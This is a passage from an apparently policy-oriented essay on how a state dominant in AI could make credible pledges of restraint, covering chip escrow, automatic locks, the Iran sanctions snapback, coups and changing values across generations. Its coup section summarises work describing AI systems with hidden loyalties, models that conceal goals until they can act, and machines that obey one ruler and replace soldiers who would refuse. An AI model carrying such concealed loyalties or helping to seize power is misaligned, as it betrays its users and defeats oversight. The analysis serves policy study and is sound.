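In January 1981 the United States and Iran used an escrow to end the hostage crisis. The United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank, which would release the money once Iran had freed 52 American hostages. The hostages' plane left Tehran minutes after Reagan replaced Carter as president, and the exchange went ahead. The escrow only had to last for hours because each side had something to deliver.

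A pledge of restraint involves no delivery, so it isn't clear when the deposit should be returned. If an outside party returns it on a fixed date, an aggressive A can wait until then and attack. Returning it in instalments doesn't help much. Suppose A deposits 75, the host returns 7.5 a year, and domination is worth 50 to A. After four years the host holds only 45, so A would gain by breaking the pledge with six years of the schedule left.

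Patell and Guest suggest depositing something A can still use while it is in escrow, and think computing power is a promising candidate. A would house a large number of AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely to train and run its models. If A broke the pledge, the host would seize or destroy the chips. The alternative is to return the deposit some years after A reaches an agreed level of AI capability, which would give rivals a limited period to catch up or negotiate.

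Setting the size of the deposit is also difficult, because it has to exceed V_D, the gain from domination, and a state that AI has made much richer will give up more money for the same victory. The table assumes that V_D starts at 50 and grows in proportion to A's economy, while the deposit stays at 75.

| Growth of A's economy | V_D after 5 years | V_D after 10 years | Deposit stops deterring after |
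|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 58 | 67 | 13.7 years |
| 10% a year | 81 | 130 | 4.3 years |
| 30% a year | 186 | 689 | 1.5 years |

Nobody knows whether AI will produce growth of 30% a year, but the forecasts of dominance that frighten rivals usually come with forecasts of very fast growth. Deposited chips also lose value as A's total computing power grows. If that total doubled every year, a deposit of half A's chips would be less than 2% of it after five years.

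Patell and Guest propose increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. It is hard to imagine a leader giving up a conquest to save the original Declaration of Independence. Increasing the deposit is more plausible, but each new government has to agree to pay in. The 1981 agreement with Iran also created a second account, in the Netherlands, from which a tribunal paid American claims. Iran had to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. Iran stopped in 1992, under a new supreme leader and a new president, and in 2000 the tribunal ruled that Iran was in breach.

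The chip supply chain might offer a way round this. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, so a treaty could have them send a share of each new generation straight to the host. A successor would then have to stop the deliveries openly instead of just failing to pay.

Finally, a dominant state might take its deposit back by force. If A has a 40% chance of recovering the chips intact, its expected loss from a breach falls from 75 to 45, which is less than the gain of 50. The deposit has to be worth V_D/(1 − q), where V_D is the gain from a breach and q is the chance of recovery. That is 83 if q is 40% and 500 if q is 90%. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw A attack B, so A would have to attack B and the host at the same time.

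The reply works only if the host notices in time and still wants to act. Once B has fallen, destroying the chips won't save it and will anger a state that nobody can resist. Hosts do sometimes act against powerful states. Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its foreign reserves. But Russia had left the money within their reach and invaded anyway, perhaps because Putin didn't expect them to touch it. Nobody had told him in advance what Russia would forfeit, whereas an escrow agreement would specify this.

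### Penalties that need nobody's decision

A state could avoid relying on a host by building the penalty into its own systems. Patell and Guest call this automatic degradation. Sensors or inspectors look for signs that the state has launched a first strike. If the evidence passes an agreed test, a mechanism locks or destroys important assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial networks, for a set period or permanently. Their simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to military data centres.

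A lock can do more than a fine because it can also take away what A needs to finish the attack. Suppose a breach triggers a lock that lowers A's payoff by 30 and, by disabling the systems that run the campaign, cuts the gain from domination from 50 to 20. A then ends up with 20 − 30 = −10 and does better to keep its word. With a fine of 30 and no lock, A would gain 20. The lock only works if it acts before the campaign is over and if the sensors can recognise the breach. They might detect a missile launch, but probably not an effort to swing an election.

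False alarms are a danger to A. A mechanism with a 1% chance of going off by mistake each year has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in twenty years, and A's enemies would be watching. They might also cause a false alarm deliberately. Patell and Guest point out that forging an authenticated message may be hard, but faking physical evidence, such as radar or seismic readings, may be easier than hiding a real attack. The larger the penalty, the more certain A will want to be that nobody can fake the trigger.

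Eric Drexler's "active shields" are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, which gives the state that owns them a reason to fake evidence of one. Simpler limits are harder to fool. For example, a missile that disabled itself on entering a named country's airspace would need only to detect its own location. Engineers already lock nuclear weapons against unauthorised use, as they did with the Soviet warheads in Ukraine. But a state that installs locks on its own weapons can usually remove them, and shields reassure nobody if their owner also keeps a large arsenal that can fire first.

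A successor could also build new AI systems without the locks. If that took three years, a leader with a four-year term would have little time left to use them, and rivals might see the work under way. Patell and Guest suggest that the mechanism could treat building unlocked systems as a breach too, though they expect this to be technically very difficult.

### The sanctions snapback

The nuclear deal with Iran contained a penalty of this kind, and three governments used it in 2025. The Security Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran in Resolution 2231. A party to the deal that believed Iran was seriously failing to comply could take the matter through a dispute procedure lasting up to 35 days, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work. The party could then notify the Council, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted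 within 30 days to continue the relief. Britain, France, the United States, Russia and China could each veto continued relief, so any one of them could bring the sanctions back and none could block their return. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a reverse veto.

The Trump administration tried to use the mechanism in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Nearly all the other Council members said a country that had left could no longer use it, and the attempt failed. On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany notified the Council, which started the mechanism's 30-day wait. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), the mechanism would have lapsed on 18 October. The three governments therefore had to give notice by mid-September, which may well have hurried them.

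On 19 September a resolution to keep the relief won four of the nine votes it needed, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025). A week later the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China, both permanent members, opposed the penalty but could not stop it, and in that respect the design worked as intended.

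They could still obstruct it afterwards. Russia, China and Iran argue that the three governments skipped stages of the dispute procedure and had themselves failed to deliver the trade that Iran was promised. Sedehi points out that the Europeans had earlier used the argument about skipped stages against Iran. He adds that the committee overseeing the sanctions decides by consensus, so Russia and China can block anything it does. In September 2026 they vetoed a one-year extension for its panel of experts, although eleven members voted in favour. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the committee had no chair and could not work. The National reported in October that the United States now wants a monitoring body outside the Council. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026) quotes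 a letter of 2 December in which Iran still maintained that the resolution had expired.

The threat of the snapback also failed to keep Iran within its limits. When Iran began to exceed them in 2019, the American withdrawal had already deprived it of most of the trade it had hoped to gain from the deal, so it had much less to lose. An escrow could fail in the same way. If the host seized A's chips over a minor dispute, A would have no deposit left to lose by breaking the larger promise.

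If the United States broke its pledge, a rule like the snapback could stop it from using its Security Council veto to block a penalty, but officials in many countries would still have to freeze its assets or refuse its trade. Russia and China have shown how much a determined great power can obstruct enforcement at that stage, and a dominant one could do more. A hardware lock would not depend on officials, but nobody could correct a mistake in it.

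### The case against giving up the means

Patell and Guest defend concessions like these against the possible objection that a state shouldn't make them to its enemies. They argue that the United States would be acting for its own benefit, because a war with a near-equal power would be ruinous even if the United States won. They add that during the Cold War it sometimes shaped its nuclear forces to keep relations with Moscow stable when it could have aimed for the ability to win a nuclear war.

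Whether this reply succeeds depends on how likely the war is. In the signalling game, A loses 30 if there is a war. If a deposit of 75 cut the chance of war from 5% to 3%, the benefit would be worth 0.6, so A should refuse if it thought the chance of wrongly losing the deposit was above 0.8%. If the deposit cut the chance of war from 20% to 5%, the benefit would be worth 4.5, and A could accept a 6% chance of wrongly losing it. Experts disagree about the danger of a preventive war by at least that much. A government that thinks domination is wrong has another reason to make the deposit, since the deposit would also help stop its successors from seeking it.

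A would also be more exposed to countries outside the pledge. A lock triggered by a dispute with China could leave the United States weaker against Russia, and an earthquake or a coup in the host country could destroy the chips. The designer could limit the harm by splitting the deposit among several hosts and by exempting purely defensive systems from any lock, as the pledge does.

Extortion is harder to prevent. A host that held chips worth 75 could demand almost that much to leave them alone, and a rival that controlled the trigger could do the same. Patell and Guest worry that once the United States can make binding commitments about AI, adversaries will press it for commitments it shouldn't make. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the ability to make credible commitments as dual-use. A state that can bind itself not to attack could use the same mechanism to bind itself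 to attack unless others meet its demands. Strict, published conditions for forfeiture would help, as would having a court or several governments decide whether A had met them, though each additional judge would delay the penalty.

The proposal would have almost no support in American politics today. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to give up its sovereignty in this way, and that it is far from obvious that it should. Congressional leaders of both parties want tighter controls on chips, and an escrow would send some of the best ones to a country chosen because Washington couldn't control it. American companies are already building large data centres in the United Arab Emirates, but the US government approved them on conditions meant to keep the chips under American influence.

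Even a successor who had no wish to dominate anyone might want to end the arrangement. She would face the same false alarms, risk of theft and demands from the host as an aggressive successor, and she would know that she didn't need the restraint. But if she brought the chips home, the next president would be free of the restraint too.

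## Guard the pledge against coups and rulers who do not leave

A president who brought the chips home would still face the courts, the legislature and the voters, but someone who takes power by force can replace or ignore them. General Pervez Musharraf overthrew Pakistan's elected government in October 1999, and the following January he required senior judges to take a new oath under his emergency order. The chief justice and five other Supreme Court judges refused and lost their posts. That May, the reshaped court upheld the coup and let Musharraf amend the constitution. A board or a constitutional clause depends on officials like those judges, so either could still exist on paper after a coup without restraining anyone.

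A coup also removes most of the personal penalty for breaking a pledge. A plotter who has already risked prison or death won't worry much about looking inconsistent, and he may never face an election. In the signalling game, the part of the penalty m that falls on the state, such as the loss of a deposit abroad, would still apply, but it would deter him only if he cared about the state's losses.

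### What the law asks of a usurper

A treaty binds the state, so whoever seizes the government inherits its pledge. The leading case on governments that seize power is *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923), published by the United Nations and known to lawyers as the Tinoco arbitration. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in January 1917, held an election, introduced a new constitution and governed fairly peacefully until 1919. Britain never recognised his government. After he fell, his successors annulled his contracts, including an oil concession to a British company and transactions with the Royal Bank of Canada. Britain objected, and the two countries agreed to let William Howard Taft, the US chief justice, decide.

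Taft ruled that a government in peaceful control of a country can bind the state, even if it took power unconstitutionally and other governments refuse to recognise it. Britain still lost on the contracts themselves, because the oil concession broke Tinoco's own constitution and the bank's dealings were "full of irregularities", according to the summary in Probe International's *Annual Digest of Public International Law Cases* (1988).

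The Tinoco case concerned promises a usurper had made, but the same principle makes a usurper answerable for promises he inherits. Under it he also gains the state's legal powers, including the power to withdraw from a treaty that allows withdrawal. Taft could decide the case only because both governments had agreed to arbitrate, and a usurper who intends to break a pledge has no reason to agree.

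New military rulers often promise continuity because they want recognition and aid. The officers who took power in Mali in August 2020 immediately promised to respect existing agreements, including the peace process with Tuareg groups in the north. The government they overthrew had signed the 2015 Algiers Accords, which gave the northern regions a degree of autonomy. According to Eurasia Review's *Africa*, the junta, which is dominated by another ethnic group, tore up the accords. It did so in January 2024, once it was strong enough to do without them. By then it had made UN peacekeepers leave, and its army had retaken the Tuareg stronghold of Kidal with Russian help.

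Outsiders have limited means of punishing a coup. After soldiers overthrew Niger's president in July 2023, neighbouring states closed their borders and froze the country's assets at the regional central bank. They lifted most of the sanctions the following February, while the deposed president was still detained. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) advises American officials to isolate coup leaders while a reversal is still possible, but to negotiate and prepare to make concessions once the leaders have consolidated power. If a coup took place in a dominant state, foreign governments would have almost nothing to withhold from it.

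### Replacing the people who refuse

Coups often fail because too few people will carry them out. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev two days before he was due to sign a treaty giving more power to the Soviet republics. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. But an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, some troops changed sides, and the coup collapsed in three days.

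Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. It describes systems far more capable than any that existed when it was written. They would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and cyber-attack, and could control robots able to replace soldiers.

A head of state could use such systems to replace soldiers and civil servants with machines that obey only her. This could happen through carelessness as well as by design. If an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the commander-in-chief without deciding which comes first, the robots might carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would refuse. Forethought expects such mistakes to be more likely in a war or an emergency, because governments would deploy systems in a hurry.

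AI could also carry hidden loyalties. A company executive might have systems built that appear to serve their users but would act for him when he chose. If AI systems did most of the work of building the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on without anyone else knowing, and it might reach an army's AI systems years later. Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they can act on it, though Forethought accepts that the deception is crude and that putting such a goal into a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult today.

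Finally, a few officials or executives might keep the best systems for themselves. The cost of training AI is pushing smaller developers out, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security reasons. Inside a project, secrecy rules could shut out most employees, and AI could replace the researchers who now need access to do their jobs. A small group would then have much better advice and hacking ability than the people trying to stop it.

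Forethought includes established democracies among the states at risk of a coup because they depend heavily on human loyalty. Soldiers there support democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same, so few of them attempt a coup. Machines that obeyed one person would make that expectation irrelevant. A plotter wouldn't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stayed out. An elected leader could also take power gradually, using AI to watch opponents, prosecute them selectively and win elections until few checks remained.

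A pledge of restraint is most at risk in the leading AI country. Forethought warns that people who seized power there could end up controlling the rest of the world.

### Objections to the argument

Armies buy new equipment slowly and test it carefully, and tools for finding hidden loyalties may improve as fast as the methods for hiding them. Forethought accepts both points but argues that competition between armies will speed up deployment, and that outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to its models and training data.

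The argument also depends on one project getting well ahead. Forethought notes that only three companies had ever topped a demanding science test by April 2025, but rivals of similar strength could examine one another's systems and would have a commercial interest in exposing a hidden loyalty. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater with a single project, though it thinks several similar ones would still leave a serious risk.

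A plotter also needs to trust his AI systems. If auditors can't tell whom a system serves, he may not be able to tell either, and a system that can overthrow a government could overthrow him next. Forethought accepts that this could happen, but points out that it would not save the government. Doubt about the system's loyalty would deter a cautious plotter more than a reckless one.

The most practical objection is that a leader who wants power can abolish the safeguards first. Forethought agrees that this is a real risk but argues that a government can't rewrite its contracts with suppliers on its own, and that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they already had the means.

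### How often coups happen

No one has yet staged a coup of the kind Forethought describes, so historical counts cover only ordinary coups. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state to remove the chief executive. Starting from 14 earlier lists, they checked 1,259 alleged coups and rejected most as rumours, rebellions, protests or events they couldn't verify. They ended with 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded, meaning the plotters held power for at least seven days.

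More than two thirds of the coup attempts took place in Africa and the Americas. Europe had 12, four of which succeeded. About a quarter of successful coups overthrew elected governments. Poverty is strongly associated with coup attempts, according to a summary of the research in The NewsHawks. The political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975.

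Coups became less frequent after the 1960s, when 12 succeeded in 1963 and another 12 in 1966. VOA's *By The Numbers* gives Powell and Thyne's total as 492 attempts by October 2023. This implies fewer than three a year after 2010, compared with more than seven a year before, although later editions may also have revised earlier events. In the decade before 2021, an average of one coup a year succeeded, according to Noon Post's figures from the same data. The rate has risen since. allAfrica counted 11 successful coups and five failed ones in Africa between 2020 and December 2025, and Myanmar's army seized power in 2021.

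Powell and Thyne have since added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and say larger revisions are coming. The presidential guard and Russian-backed troops defeated that attempt, according to THISDAY's *Why Government by Coup d’État is Recidivist in Africa* (2026), so the general who took power in 2023 is still in office. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* uses its own definitions and lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, so any rate depends on what the researchers count.

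### Adding coups to the arithmetic

Suppose each of ten successions brings a 2% risk that the new government breaks the pledge, and that the successions are four years apart. The pledge has an 82% chance of surviving all ten. Suppose also that the country has a 0.5% chance of a successful coup each year, and that every coup ends the pledge. Its chance of avoiding a coup for 40 years is also about 82%. Multiplying the two gives

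0.98¹⁰ × 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

The pledge therefore has about a 67% chance of lasting 40 years. Ordinary successions and coups contribute almost equally to the risk, because the 0.5% coup risk applies every year, while the 2% succession risk applies only once every four years. The cumulative risk would reach State B's 20% limit after about 22 years, or after 44 without coups.

The table repeats the calculation with other coup risks. Each historical rate is the number of successful coups divided by the approximate number of countries in the world.

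| Yearly risk of a successful coup | Comparison | No coup in 40 years | Pledge survives 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Guess for a rich democracy | 96% | 79% |
| 0.5% | World average, 2011–2020 | 82% | 67% |
| 1% | World average, 2020–2025 | 67% | 55% |
| 2.5% | World average, 1950–2010 | 36% | 30% |

A yearly coup risk of 0.5% is probably too high for a country like the United States if the future resembles the past, and might be too low if Forethought is right. The assumption that every coup ends the pledge is pessimistic. If only half of coups ended it, the pledge would have a 74% chance of surviving at the same yearly risk.

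The two risks may also affect each other. A leader blocked by the board and the constitution might remove them by force. If strict legal limits cut the risk at each succession from 2% to 1% but raised the yearly coup risk from 0.5% to 0.8%, the pledge's chance of lasting 40 years would fall slightly, to 66%.

### Does dominance make a coup more tempting?

A plotter might weigh the prize against the punishment. If he has a chance p of success, gains V by succeeding and loses C by failing, he tries when

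pV > (1 − p)C

Suppose a coup has a 5% chance of success and a potential plotter would lose 100 if it failed. He would attempt it only if ruling the country were worth more than 1,900 to him. If ruling is normally worth 1,000, he stays loyal. But if dominance raises that value to 4,000, because the ruler could now command other countries and perhaps stay in power for good, he attempts the coup.

The argument against this is that the prize V matters very little when the chance of success p is tiny. With a 0.1% chance, the prize would have to exceed 99,900 for a coup to be worth attempting. The American presidency has been among the most valuable offices in the world since 1945, and nobody has taken it by force. Many coups have taken place in poor countries, where there is much less to seize. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on irregular changes of power, also finds in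 its statistical analysis that the expected chance of success has a significant effect on whether plotters try. A dominant state would also have more to lose from a coup, and its government could spend more on preventing one.

Dominance probably raises the risk, but only where something else has already made success plausible. Forethought's argument matters here because the technology that made a state dominant might raise p and V together.

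A pledge could raise or lower the risk of a coup. A usurper would gain less by taking office if he couldn't use the state's AI abroad without forfeiting chips held in another country. But some officers might see the pledge itself as a betrayal. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers after voters had approved self-determination for Algeria. The attempt failed within days, partly because conscripts heard President Charles de Gaulle condemn it on the radio and refused to join.

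### Rulers who stay

If a ruler never leaves office, no successor can break the pledge. He also has more reason to keep his word, because he expects to live with the consequences. In the earlier example of lost trust, a leader certain to stay in office kept a promise, while a leader with only an even chance of staying broke it. Rivals can also study such a ruler for decades and learn what he wants.

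Yet both clear breaches among the earlier historical cases, over Hong Kong and Ukraine, came under long-serving rulers whom nobody at home could easily remove. A ruler's aims can also change while he is in power. If a restrained ruler has a 1% chance each year of turning aggressive, the pledge has a 67% chance of lasting 40 years, the same as in the example with elections and coups. If he did turn aggressive, no election would replace him with someone more restrained.

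Rulers often extend their time in office without using soldiers, as Xi Jinping did when China's legislature removed the presidential term limit in 2018. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 events in which sitting leaders seized extra power, so their coup rates leave this danger out. E-International Relations' *Towards a Better Understanding of the Underlying Conditions of Coups in Africa* (2021) found that, in a little over a decade, presidents had tampered with term limits to stay longer in at least 14 African countries and had tried and failed in another five. Other governments tend to object less to such extensions than to military takeovers.

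A ruler who stays on can also provoke a coup. In Guinea, President Alpha Condé used a constitutional referendum in March 2020 to reset his term limits and won a third term later that year, and soldiers overthrew him in 2021. Yekple and Mitkov's *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (2026) reports that 54% of people in a survey of 39 African countries would accept a military takeover if elected leaders abused their power. Most of those who support intervention want the soldiers to hand power back. But none of the coups between 2020 and 2025 had led to a return to civilian rule. The military leaders of Chad and Gabon held elections, but these kept them in office.

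AI might make such rulers much harder to remove. Even a dictator needs soldiers, tax collectors and workers, and has to keep enough of them content. Forethought fears that a ruler who could replace them all with loyal AI systems might stay in power indefinitely, and might have those systems keep pursuing his goals far into the future. A restrained ruler could be tempted to protect the pledge in the same way. Rivals would then have to trust that his systems really had the goal he claimed, and no one inside the country could correct a mistake.

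### Safeguards that also protect the pledge

Forethought recommends that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers, or require several officials' approval, with judges able to veto unlawful ones. The same checks would apply to an order to attack another country in breach of the pledge. If three officials each had a 10% chance of approving an illegal order, and they decided independently, all three would approve it one time in a thousand. If one leader had chosen all three for their loyalty, the chance might be close to 10%, so the appointment rules matter as much as the number of officials.

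Armed forces should also buy AI from several suppliers that use models from different AI projects. Otherwise, a hidden loyalty in one project's models could end up in every weapon. With three separate suppliers of equal size, a plotter who corrupted one would control a third of the systems, which might still be enough for a coup unless the other two thirds could intervene in time.

Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with coups or breaches of the pledge. Forethought admits that this is hard to specify, because in a constitutional crisis each side claims to be acting lawfully. If the systems obeyed a committee that interpreted the rules, the committee could take power itself. To uphold the pledge, the systems would also have to judge whether an attack was really self-defence. An elected government might reasonably object to weapons that could refuse its orders.

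Sharing information about the systems with legislators from every party, independent auditors and employees would let more people notice a plot or a planned breach, but more people could then leak dangerous capabilities. Forethought accepts that merging AI projects into one could improve security and reduce racing, but opposes it unless other risks make it necessary. A state that has made a pledge has another reason to be cautious about merging, because rivals may take a single national project as a sign that it is seeking dominance.

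A foreign host holding the state's chips could cut off access after a coup, since the new ruler would have no authority over the host's officials. The host would need a clear test for when to act. American law bars direct aid to a government after a military coup unless officials waive the ban. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that declaring a coup too early can help an unstable attempt succeed, while delay can look like acceptance. Powell and Thyne's seven-day threshold would be easy to apply, but a week might be too long to wait. Their definition of a coup also doesn't cover a leader who stays in office after her legal term ends, so the host's test should.

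Allied governments could also share the power to decide. Forethought's example is the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, in which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised that neither country would use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945, before the bombing of Japan. By 1947 the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs, Roosevelt was dead, and members of Congress who learned of the secret agreement were angry that Britain had a veto. In January 1948 Britain, which wanted American technical information, agreed to give up the veto.

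## Plan for generations with different values

Britain gave up its veto in a negotiation, so both governments knew that the promise had ended. A promise can also lapse without anyone ending it, when later leaders change what it means. In 1823 President James Monroe warned European powers not to found new colonies in the Americas. In 1904 Theodore Roosevelt cited the same doctrine to claim that the United States could police its southern neighbours if they misgoverned themselves, and American troops later occupied Haiti and the Dominican Republic for years.

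The sample pledge forbids a state to "trick" another people into adopting its beliefs. If most people in fifty years take advice from AI assistants, and nearly all of those assistants come from one country, officials could sincerely disagree about whether an assistant that shares its makers' opinions is tricking anyone. Voters could also stop caring about the pledge even if its wording stays clear.

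### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a letter of September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He thought the earth belongs to the living, who may use it as they please but shouldn't leave it to their children loaded with debt. Otherwise, a king could borrow so much in Genoa that the interest took up all the rents in France, and the French would have to hand their country over to the Genoese.

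He then used a French table of ages at death to calculate how long a generation lasts. In a country with 23,994 births a year, 348,417 people would be over 21 at any time, and half of them would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that every law and every constitution should expire after 19 years, because by then most of the people who could have agreed to it are gone. He wrote that the power to repeal a law is not equivalent to having it expire, because representation is unequal, factions take over public councils and bribery corrupts them.

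People live longer now than in Jefferson's time. If everyone lived to 81 and the same number turned 21 each year, half of the adults would be dead after 30 years, so his limit would be about 30 years.

Jefferson's argument allows a permanent ban on conquest, even though either figure seems to rule out a pledge with no end date. His argument is about what each generation owns, and no generation owns its neighbour's country, so the ban takes nothing from later citizens that he thought was theirs. His objection does apply in full to the arrangements that make the ban believable. Chips held abroad, foreign inspections and locks that might go off by mistake all burden people who never agreed to them, much as a debt does.

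Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the dead also leave improvements, and that people who benefit from these can fairly inherit some of the debt. A debt taken on to repel a conquest, for example, helps people not yet born. A pledge that prevented a war would benefit later generations in the same way, although they might not know it.

Madison's practical objections matter more for the design of a pledge. He wrote that if property laws expired on a fixed date, property would lose value as the date approached, and people who wanted to revive the old rules would fight those who wanted new ones. Similarly, a pledge due to expire in 2050 would reassure rival states less in 2049 than in 2031.

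James Madison preferred to assume that people consent to old laws unless they object. This works well enough for a law that people live under every day, since they know what it requires of them. It is less convincing for a pledge of restraint, which might require nothing of them for decades, so voters who have never objected may never have thought about it.

### A man who distrusts his older self

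The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that a person may change so much that we can reasonably speak of a later self. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit great estates and, as a socialist, means to give them to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse even if he begs her, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she could reasonably believe that her husband can't release her from the promise, because she made it to the young man.

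Parfit notes that I can clearly promise to help you and all your later selves, just as I can promise to help your children. But if I promise that I and all my later selves will help you, someone can object that I can commit only my present self. The sample pledge makes both kinds of promise. It is owed to every state, whoever governs it, which raises no difficulty. It also declares that every later government of the pledging state will owe the promise, which a later generation would dispute.

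Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses this point to argue against the nobleman. If nobody can bind a different self, the young man can't sign away land that only his later self will own. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed over twenty years, so she may no longer owe the promise. A state that relies on a board or a foreign host faces the same problem, since the guardians also grow old and hand over to people with other values.

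A state's pledge is in one respect easier to defend than the nobleman's. He gives away something his older self would otherwise have had a right to keep, whereas a later government would have no right to overthrow its neighbour even without the pledge.

### Holmes and Waldron on binding later majorities

The political theorist Stephen Holmes defended constitutional limits in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). Kis, in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), says Holmes's main point is that a crowd can't decide anything until it has a procedure for deciding. If every vote reopened the rules for voting, later majorities would be less free, because they couldn't settle anything. Fixing the rules in advance therefore limits later generations but also enables them to make decisions.

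Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, answered him in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998). He doesn't count a voting procedure as precommitment, because it doesn't exclude any particular decision. Ulysses did exclude one, with good reason, since he was calm when he gave the order and knew that the Sirens would cloud his mind. A legislature that disagrees with its predecessors has usually thought about the question and reached another view, and Waldron sees no reason to treat the earlier majority's opinion as the people's real one. He thinks a rule that delayed the vote would be enough to guard against brief panics. He also notes that Ulysses gave his crew exact instructions, whereas judges have to interpret abstract principles.

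Kis accepts that political communities differ from Ulysses but thinks Waldron's objections would apply equally to the parliaments Waldron wants to defend, because elected representatives are also a small group who don't take exact instructions from voters. Kis suggests that people can have good reason to bind themselves, even if they don't expect to go mad, when one procedure is more likely than another to reach correct decisions.

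Holmes's best argument doesn't support a pledge of restraint, because such a pledge forbids a particular decision rather than setting the rules for voting. Waldron's objections are less serious than they seem. His remedy of delay assumes that the temptation will pass, but the temptation to use AI dominance might last as long as the dominance does. He also defends citizens' right to settle their own disagreements, and a majority has a much weaker claim to decide what happens to foreigners.

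Waldron's point about sincere disagreement still counts against a sweeping pledge. A future majority might want to stop a genocide in a neighbouring country, and could reasonably ask why a parliament elected forty years earlier should prevent it from doing so. But an exception for such cases would be as open to abuse as the exception for defence.

### How quickly values change

In 1971 the political scientist Ronald Inglehart predicted that Western Europe's values would change as its older citizens died. He argued that people form their basic values in youth and mostly keep them. Surveys in six countries had asked people to choose two of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. He called people who chose the first two materialists and those who chose the last two postmaterialists. Materialists outnumbered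 postmaterialists by about four to one overall and by more than ten to one among people over 65, but the youngest adults were roughly evenly split. By 2006 the two groups were about the same size across the six countries, and the generations had largely kept their differences as they aged.

A pledge could lose its majority in the same way, without anyone changing their mind. If 70% of adults support it when the state signs, but only 40% of each later group of new adults do, support falls by half a percentage point a year under the assumptions about lifespan used above. It reaches 60% after 20 years and drops below half after 40.

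Ronald Inglehart, Bi Puranen and Christian Welzel reported in 2015 that people had become less willing to fight for their country in most places where they had come to value individual choice more. Such voters seem unlikely to demand an empire. But they might also care more than their grandparents did about political prisoners in a neighbouring country, so a candidate who promises to free that country's people could appeal to them.

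Apparent generational trends can also mislead. In 2016 Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk reported that 72% of Americans born before the Second World War rated living in a democracy as essential, against about 30% of those born since 1980. Critics replied that Foa and Mounk had counted only people who gave the top score on a ten-point scale, and that young people have often been less enthusiastic about democracy than older people. One survey can't show whether a generation will keep its views as it ages, so a rival needs decades of data to find out.

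### A norm that people dropped when it became costly

In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan, according to Gallup. In a 2015 Pew survey, 56% did. Many scholars took the decline as evidence of a taboo against nuclear weapons. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, tested this by asking Americans to imagine a war like the one with Japan. Iran has attacked an American warship, the United States has invaded, and the president can either fight on, probably losing 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city.

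About 60% of respondents supported using a nuclear bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians, according to Scott Sagan in The Harvard Crimson (2017). When the bomb would kill two million, almost half preferred using it and 59% said they would approve if the president did, according to Washington Monthly. A leader thinking of breaking a pledge would notice that more people would approve of the decision afterward than had preferred it.

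In another version of the scenario, the United States could end the war by letting Ayatollah Ali Khamenei remain a spiritual leader without political power. More than 40% of respondents still preferred to kill 100,000 Iranians, according to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*. Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was unlikely to seriously constrain a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons in such a war.

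Later studies qualify this finding but don't overturn it. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and reported in 2022 that many people in all four countries would support a nuclear strike that offered a clear military advantage. In 2020, Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated part of the original study using conventional bombs. Most of their respondents thought it wrong to target civilians, and support for the bombing was lower among those first asked about the laws of war.

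These respondents were choosing between foreign civilians and their own soldiers. A dominant state could keep its pledge without losing any soldiers, which should make restraint easier to support. But a government that wanted to attack would describe the neighbour as a deadly threat, and the choice would then look much like the one in the survey. Carpenter and Montgomery's result gives some reason to remind people regularly of their promises, before anyone asks them to abandon them.

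### If values stopped changing

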